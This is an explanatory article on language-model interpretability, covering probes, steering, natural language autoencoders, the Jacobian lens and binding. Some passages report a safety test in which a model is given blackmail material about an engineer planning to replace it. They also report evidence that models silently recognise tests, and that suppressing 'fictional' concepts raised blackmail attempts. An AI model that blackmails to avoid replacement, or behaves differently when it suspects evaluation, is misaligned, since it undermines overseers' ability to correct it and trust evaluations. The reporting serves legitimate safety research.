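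New probes recovered their original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. In a small transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, erasing one direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. In Mamba, a pretrained language model with a different design, erasing one direction made almost no difference on another task. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance, and the same Mamba model lost nearly all its ability. In two small pretrained models, this full removal reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, while removing as many random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. The information may still survive in a nonlinear form. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly reports that after researchers removed the directions associated with the language a text is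 in, newly trained probes still identified the language more than 99.7 per cent of the time.

Steering, the opposite of erasing, adds a direction to a hidden state while the model is writing. Much of the evidence that models plan ahead comes from steering them partway through a poem.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". The wording before the rhyme changed along with the rhyme, which suggests the model was leading up to a word it had already selected.

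That evidence consists of a few examples from a model whose parameters are not public. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states at the end of first lines that call for one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference:

$$s = m\,(\bar{h}_{\text{new rhyme}}-\bar{h}_{\text{old rhyme}}),\qquad m=1.5 .$$

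Maar and colleagues then added $s$ at a single token near the end of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme did without steering. They conclude that planning of this kind exists even in models with 1 billion parameters.

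Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a future word also causes it to write words that prepare for that word. They studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering often changed the rhyme in the larger models, so these did represent it in advance. But the words they wrote under steering were no better as preparation for the new rhyme. When the researchers kept steering towards that rhyme, the model was equally likely to reach it from the original words of the second line.

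They did find that the model prepares for upcoming words over a shorter distance. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to produce "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at that point, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Both studies found that models can represent a rhyme well before they write it. It is much less certain whether open-weight models of this size build a whole line around the rhyme.

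### Translating hidden states into English

A probe can only answer a question that somebody has thought of asking. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One of them, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to produce the original hidden state. Training makes the expected squared distance between the two as small as possible:

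$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the text and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of each hidden state, and training favours those that lead to the closest reconstructions.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

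$$1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. Always producing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so a fifth to two fifths of the variation is lost on the way through English.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the two copies are unlikely to have developed a private code in which odd word choices carry the information.

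They returned to the carrot couplet with Opus 4.6. The NLA's description of the hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were odd, including one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the hidden state with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, although it worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an NLA at a different layer. The description captured something that affects the rhyme, but apparently not the whole plan.

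A vector made from text about mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its system prompt (standing instructions) promised a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) description and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two descriptions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which they take as evidence that the NLA had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the vector might act like an extra instruction, in which case the experiment shows that the hidden state affects the choice, but not that it is a belief.

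### Facts about the user and unspoken suspicions

NLA descriptions often mention things the text only implies, such as a user's gender or occupation. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the one obvious clue in the message, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. This is good evidence for the NLA because the faulty data existed independently of its descriptions.

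Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an NLA can bring out information that a model doesn't give when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, the model did better with NLA descriptions of its hidden states than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did far better still from the text alone, so at least for these facts, the gap between what a model holds and what it can report seems to close as models improve.

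Other descriptions suggest that a model recognises a test without saying so. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In one run it declined to use the material and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description contained the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions contained signs that the model recognised a test on 26 per cent of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in less than 1 per cent of conversations with real users. A conversation counted if even one of 50 sampled descriptions showed this awareness, so the percentages depend on the counting method.

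Because nobody can check a suspicion that the model does not express, the researchers varied how test-like the conditions were and looked at whether the signs changed accordingly. The signs were more common in tests than in real use. They increased when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, decreased when they steered it away, and generally became rarer when they rewrote test questions to sound realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a hidden state that registers artificial wording or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. The results are stronger evidence that Opus 4.6 distinguishes tests from ordinary use than that it believes it is being tested.

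### Invented details

The descriptions also contain false statements. One description for the carrot couplet included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

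Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the NLAs' descriptions, 76 to 93 per cent of the claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the source text. For example, one text gave a singer's real name, and a description of it gave three different wrong names. But the descriptions were still useful enough that another language model, reading only them, correctly answered about 80 to 85 per cent of questions about the source text's topic, grammar and other properties. It also picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

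These findings are compatible because a false statement can still help the reconstructor. A description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty points to roughly the right hidden state. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs themselves, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions got better. Šekrst and Geld consider it the method's basic flaw that a text can identify a hidden state and still misdescribe it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related method whose descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although simple linear probes were better at classifying the same hidden states.

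However, a claim about what the model is about to do can be correct even if nothing in the text supports it. The planned "rabbit", for example, was not in the source text. An NLA would be most valuable for claims like these, but they are also the hardest to check.

The verbalizer has the same problem as Liu's decoder. It is a complete language model, so it could infer something from a hidden state that the original model never worked out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, earlier verbalizers did no better with hidden states than with the input text alone.

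Bazzani and Mossing reduced the falsehoods in the descriptions by rewarding claims that a judge could verify and penalising those it could refute. This worked as a short final stage of training but made the descriptions vague when used throughout. They also tested whether the descriptions show why Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer, in particular whether it would have answered differently without a misleading hint. After the early stages of training, neither more training nor changes to the method improved the results on this test, perhaps because hidden states contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

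## Concepts formed while reading, and those available for reasoning

A model could in principle answer questions about a text while representing only its wording: which words occurred, in what order, and what usually follows them. To test whether it also represents the content, researchers can change the wording but keep the content, for instance by translating the text. If the model represents the content, something in its hidden states should stay the same. Researchers can also rearrange the words to change the content, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", and check whether something in the hidden states changes in a way that fits the new content.

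### Features and the Golden Gate Bridge

A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that stands for one concept or property. Whether it is a concept in the philosopher's sense is a separate matter. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state $h$ as

$$h \approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are learned directions, and nearly all of the activations $a_i$ are zero for any one hidden state. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the directions should mean. Researchers look at the texts for which $a_i$ is largest and give the feature a name that fits them.

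The most famous example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). A name like this is justified only if the feature responds whenever the bridge comes up (sensitivity), if it responds only then (specificity), and if changing it changes what the model does.

Anthropic reports that the feature responded to English mentions of the bridge, to discussions of it in languages including Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it. These inputs share almost no wording, so the feature can't just be detecting a particular string of letters.

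The result for specificity is more mixed. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate how well texts fitted the feature's name, and when the feature was strongly active, the text was nearly always about the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Both can be true if weak activations are much more common than strong ones. The name then describes the strong activations, and it is unclear what the weak ones contribute.

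When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature as a causal test, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge, so later layers evidently use the feature. But a feature that only made the words "Golden Gate" more likely would have a similar effect, so the test is weak evidence that the feature represents a concept.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word close in meaning to "small", in the right language each time. Making one particular word more likely would not produce synonyms in all three languages. The overlap between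 languages was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

### Commonplace, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

One test in a study from Brown University and other institutions keeps the words and changes the content. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether models distinguish four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. Chilling a drink "using yesterday" is inconceivable, because yesterday is not the kind of thing that can chill a drink.

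Earlier studies had compared the probabilities that a model gives to such sentences, and concluded that models distinguish the categories poorly. But many things affect a sentence's probability, including how common its words are. Lepori and colleagues looked for the distinction in the hidden states instead. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in category, such as baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) and inside a sigh (inconceivable), and saved the hidden state at each final full stop. They then averaged the differences:

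$$\bar{v}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right).$$

To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's hidden state had the larger dot product with $\bar{v}$. An average has very little capacity to learn, so the worry that a powerful probe might learn the task itself hardly applies. The sentences in the four categories were about equally rare in ordinary text, so the vectors could not simply be measuring frequency.

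The vectors came from one collection of sentences, and the researchers tested them on three others. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed sentence probability for every pair of categories, sometimes by a wide margin. They were reliable on pairs like the teacher and the laptop. They also worked when the nonsensical sentence had the more closely related words. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" fits the topic better than the same sentence with "traveler", although a traveler can fund research and a microscope cannot. Sentence probability gave systematically wrong results on these pairs.

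Below 2 billion parameters, the results were mixed, and sentence probability distinguished probable events from inconceivable ones better than the vectors did. The threshold is approximate because it is based on five models above it and six below. Four of those six are versions of GPT-2, released in 2019, so some of the gap may be due to age and training instead of size.

The distinctions also appeared in a consistent order. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and last improbable from impossible. Lepori and colleagues found this order as model size increased, from early layers to late ones, and over the course of OLMo-2-7B's training. Young children also have trouble distinguishing the improbable from the impossible.

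To compare the models with people, the researchers reduced each sentence to three numbers, its dot products with three of the vectors. They then used a simple statistical model to predict from these numbers how many people would put the sentence in each category. The table shows Gemma-2-9B's results for some of the sentences. The first column of figures is the share of people who called the event possible, and the other two are predictions.

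| Someone is about to... | People | From the vectors | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The statistical model learned from human answers to other sentences, so Gemma did not produce these percentages itself. But the information that separates five days from five years must have come from Gemma's hidden states, and sentence probability barely separates them. People disagreed most about sentences that lay between the clusters.

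Lepori and colleagues provide good evidence that fairly small models represent whether an event could happen, but only preliminary evidence that these vectors affect what the models write. They added the vectors to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentences. Without steering, Gemma completed a sentence about fixing a car with "a hammer and a screwdriver". Its completions included "a broken mirror" when steered towards the impossible, and "a smile" when steered towards the inconceivable. Other completions were fragments, and Llama still completed a sentence about hitting a ball with "a bat" when steered towards the inconceivable.

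### Deriving the Jacobian lens

A model may use a concept only for one narrow purpose, such as choosing the next word, or it may be able to use it for whatever a question requires. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that only a small part of what a model represents is available for this broader use. They identify that part by finding which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

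An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a hidden state from an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final hidden state. This works well in late layers but mostly gives gibberish in early ones, because the later layers have not yet transformed the vector. Gurnee and colleagues correct for what those later layers typically do.

Suppose someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For very small changes, doubling $\delta$ doubles the shift, so a matrix can describe the relationship:

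$$\delta h_{\text{final},t'}\approx\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

This matrix is the Jacobian. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final vector changes when the $j$-th number of the earlier vector changes. It differs from text to text, because a push towards "basketball" has one effect in a sports report and another in a shopping list. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

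$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Averaging keeps the effects that a change has in most contexts, while those peculiar to one text tend to cancel out. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last steps, a rescaling and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

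The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the top entries are the concepts that the lens finds in the hidden state. The logit lens is the same formula with $J_\ell$ replaced by the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged.

Each vocabulary item $w$ also has its own direction, the J-lens vector $v_w=J_\ell^{\top}u_w$, where $u_w$ is essentially the item's row in the unembedding matrix. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, on average over contexts, a small push in this direction raises the item's score more than an equal push in any other direction.

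The Jacobian lens has to include later positions, as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models retrieve facts about Jordan at his name, before they reach the word "sport". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", but the model may well output it later. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, *MicroLens* (2026) reports that the Jacobian lens finds the state in Gemma-3-4B-it at "Dallas" from about layer 7 of 34, while the logit lens finds it only from layer 22.

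The tuned lens trains a separate predictor to guess the model's output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a question about the colour of a planet. It showed "red" almost throughout, whereas the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens had learned to predict the answer, so it tended to skip the steps in between.

The Jacobian lens sometimes reveals an assessment of the text. In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the user's request, the top entries were "safely", "safe" and "maximum" if the dose was 1,000 milligrams. If it was 8,000, a dangerous overdose, they were "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". Before the model was trained as an assistant, the top entries were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Training to predict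 text was apparently not enough to make the concept of danger available at that point, even though the earlier version went on to give similar answers.

### What J-space contains

Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of vectors that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with no negative weights:

$$\Big\{\sum_{w\in S}c_w v_w \;:\; |S|\le k,\ c_w\ge 0\Big\}.$$

$k$ is usually 25 or less. Without a limit, practically any vector would qualify, because the vocabulary has more items than a hidden state has dimensions. The part of a hidden state that lies in J-space is the closest such sum. In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. J-space has meaningful contents only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. After that, the lens mostly shows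 the next word.

The start of this range also coincides with a change that researchers can detect without the lens. In one experiment, they replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the hidden state was a similar blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, the ambiguity was usually resolved, and the hidden state was close to what one of the two countries alone would have produced. A slight change in the blend could switch it from one country to the other.

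The number of concepts a model can hold at once depends on how they are related. While Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were among the lens's top entries at any point. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 were among the top entries after the first few words, including those it had not yet read. The model had evidently represented the category. When the list switched to colours, the animals dropped out of the top entries within a few words.

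J-space can also hold something that the text contradicts. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens. But a probe for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, stayed almost unchanged, although it responded strongly to actual Python. The model kept the imagined language separate from the code's actual language.

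### Replacing a step in the reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues had already replaced the internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a larger scale. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped how strongly the hidden state pointed towards "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

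With invented numbers, suppose the J-lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (5, 1, 2). The exchange gives (1, 5, 2), and the third number, which may hold anything else, stays the same. Real J-lens vectors are not at right angles, so the general formula is

$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),\qquad c=V^{+}h ,$$

where the two columns of $V$ are the J-lens vectors, $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which finds the two coordinates $c$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them.

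On 50 questions with one hidden step, swapping the concept at that step (for example, "spider" for "ant") made the new correct answer the model's first choice 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers directly, before the model had worked out the answer. This suggests that the swap doesn't work merely because the vector for "ant" already contains some of the new answer, "6", since both swaps should then work at the same depth.

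The researchers also tested whether J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. Without using the lens, they found a direction for each hidden step by averaging over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They then split each direction into a part inside J-space, which accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while exchanging the remainder changed it in 28 per cent. When they also held the concept's J-space content at its normal value, exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 6 per cent.

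A concept should also be usable for more than one purpose. The same swap of "France" for "China" made Sonnet 4.5 give the answer for China to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, including 42 of 48 for countries but none for numbers. The number words were only weakly present in J-space before the swap, so the model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in a way the lens doesn't capture.

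The position of the exchange also matters. *MicroLens* reports that in Gemma-3-4B-it, exchanging "Texas" for "California" at the word "Dallas" makes the model answer "Sacramento". The same exchange at the last token makes it name a state instead of the capital. By then, the state may be readable but no longer in the right place for the model to use it to find the capital.

In longer calculations, several steps appear in order. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing out any steps. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, each in later layers than the one before.

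### Taking the concepts away

J-space would matter less to the dispute if models needed it for everything. To test whether they do, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage followed by different tasks, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
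| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was the same across eight passages. "Spanish" was about equally visible in the lens for all the tasks, but only some of the tasks depended on it. The model continued writing in Spanish by using information about the language that the swap had not changed.

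Sometimes information doesn't appear in J-space until the model is asked for it. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of even width, which requires keeping some count of characters, yet no numbers appear in the lens as it writes. When asked for the width of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke its lines.

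In the broader suppression test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, so that the test would remove its reasoning but not its answers. Most predictions on ordinary text hardly changed. Where they did change, the model wrote something plausible but generic, and might, for example, miss the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

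They then tried suppression on 14 tasks. Even the heaviest suppression had almost no effect on judging the sentiment or grammar of a text, finding the odd one out, answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, or picking an answer out of a passage. Accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from almost perfect to near zero. Performance also dropped on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, recalling trivia and decoding a simple cipher, with Sonnet 4.5 falling well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Suppression affected mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working. Written working can apparently replace part of what J-space does, which may also be why brief written reasoning helped models with the question about the vegan and Brandade.

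### Objections and limits

The reviewer, who wrote at Anthropic's request, is convinced that models have something like a working memory for intermediate results. The reviewer found the exchanges most persuasive, but considers a simpler explanation for some of them. A model might have a general direction for "Frenchness", which gives "France" when combined with "is a country" and "Paris" when combined with "is a capital". It could then find the capital of the country that makes champagne by adding two facts in parallel, without France as an intermediate step. In Claude, however, exchanging the hidden step works earlier than exchanging the answer, which counts against this explanation.

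The evidence from Qwen 3.6 27B is less clear. The reviewer and two colleagues found that the lens worked for questions across languages and for recognising typos. But for questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. They suspect that their questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris were related in the simpler way. The tests of poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. The central claims therefore have some support outside Claude, but the most demanding examples of internal reasoning do not have any yet.

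The reviewer is also cautious about concluding that the model uses English as its internal language. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger", and replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese for "long". This is strong evidence that the two languages share the concept, but weaker evidence that the model works in English, since English words might rank higher simply because their unembedding vectors are longer.

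Interventions are harder to interpret when a model is writing at length. In the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model may no longer have recognised that it was being tested. A more mundane explanation, in the review's view, is that it became less likely to write these words in its reasoning and continued differently because they were missing.

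A new finding also came from Qwen's vocabulary, which contains single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". The lens showed these tokens on ambiguous sentences such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". Qwen normally recognised the pun, but it praised the egg's nutritional value when steered away from these tokens. The reviewer calls the result preliminary because the examples were hand-picked and strong steering can simply damage a model.

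Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens is only an approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows mathematically that it comes close to the best possible linear readout under idealised assumptions, and works out the errors when hidden states depart from those assumptions. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. The lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, either because nothing is there or because it fails that far from the output. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will need J-space.

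The lens is also limited to single tokens. A concept such as "black hole" has no vector of its own, so a reader sees at best "black". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses such fragments to propose longer phrases and checks which phrase best fits the hidden state. On 2,400 questions in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the method ranked the hidden concept among its top ten candidates 36.6 per cent of the time. A variant with a different lens reached 54.5 per cent, and an extension that Gurnee and colleagues had proposed reached 21.7 per cent.

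The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a few contents available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see close similarities but urge caution, since Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its experiences. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls J-space an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything, and the results on reasoning don't depend on the answer.

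### Fluency without reasoning

With much of J-space suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluent text that fitted its context, but it lost most of its ability to reason through an unstated step. Fluency is therefore poor evidence of comprehension, as sceptics argue. Some standard tests are poor evidence too, because a model that can find an answer in a passage or judge its sentiment may still be unable to combine what it has read with anything else.

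The swaps count against the sceptics' view. If Sonnet 4.5 had only matched the wording of the question about the web-spinning animal to a stored answer, as a giant table of replies would, there would have been no intermediate "spider" to replace with "ant", and the model would not have gone on to give the right number of legs for an ant. At least some answers therefore depend on concepts that the model worked out from the text and could have used for other purposes.

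Processing outside J-space involves more than word statistics, so understanding should not be attributed to J-space alone. With "Spanish" overwritten in J-space, Sonnet 4.5 still detected a French sentence in a Spanish passage. People also read their own language without thinking of its name. J-space seems to add flexibility by letting the model use information in ways the text itself didn't call for.

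A situation model requires more than flexible access to the right concepts. The lens gives an unordered list of concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all be on it without any indication of how they are related. If a text mentions a spider and an ant, a reader also has to know which one has eight legs.

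## How things are linked to their properties and characters to their beliefs

Suppose a story has two boxes and nothing in it changes:

> The peach is in Box 1. The watch is in Box 2. Box 2 contains the

A list of the concepts in this story would be the same if the peach and the watch traded places. To answer "watch", a model also has to represent which object is in which box, which is an example of the binding problem. Psychologists study a version of this problem in people, who have to see a colour or shape as belonging to one object rather than the one beside it. A model can store facts from its training in its parameters, but this story wasn't in its training data, so the links between objects and boxes must be in its hidden states.

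### Order labels

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's LLaMA-30B short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked for each person's city. They proposed that the model marks "Alice" and "France" with one label and "Bob" and "Thailand" with another, by adding a vector to each word's hidden state:

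$$h = f(w) + b(k).$$

Here $f(w)$ represents the word and $b(k)$ is the label of the $k$-th pair, with one version for names and another for countries. Because the label doesn't depend on the words, the researchers could estimate the difference $b(2)-b(1)$ by averaging over many texts. They added this difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", swapping the labels but leaving the countries in place. The model should then put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. When they also swapped the labels of the two names, the changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

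The labels are not simply the tokens' position numbers. When Feng and Steinhardt edited the position encodings to swap the two names' positions, the answers hardly changed. The labels also work across tasks. In texts with three pairs, the model reached 88 per cent accuracy with labels estimated from the same task and 71 per cent with labels from a task about coloured shapes, where chance would give 33 per cent. One question-answering task was an exception, and the model seemed to link the items in it more directly.

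*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes research from 2024 that tied these labels to order, so the first group in the text gets the first label, the second gets the second, and so on. With order labels, a model could complete the two-box story in three steps.

1. While reading, it adds the label "first" to the hidden states at "peach" and "Box 1", and "second" to those at "watch" and "Box 2".
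2. At the second mention of Box 2, attention finds the earlier mention and copies its label, "second". The label then moves on to the last position.
3. The query at the last position now amounts to "the second object". The best match is the key at "watch", so attention copies in the word "watch".

No single hidden state has to contain an inventory of both boxes, which fits the probe results for CodeLlama-13B.

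Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested whether a question leads the model to a position in the order of facts. Zhou measured how the last hidden state changes when the question switches from the first fact in a list to the second, and averaged the change over many lists. If the question does lead to a position, adding this average to the hidden state for a question about the first fact in a new list, with different names and foods, should make the model answer with the second fact of that list. Across switches between all positions in lists of four facts, this worked 84 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and 36 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, while random vectors almost never worked. The position depends on the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. If Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third person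 but belongs to the second fact, and in at least 96 per cent of such cases the hidden state was closer to the typical state for the second fact than for the third.

### Long lists and other routes

Order labels work best in short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer ones in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found two further routes from a question to its answer. Their experiment used pairs of texts like these:

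- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Researchers ran the model on one text. At a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, they replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from a second text. The new answer shows what the transplanted state pointed to.

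| Route | What the state points to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

If the transplant had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

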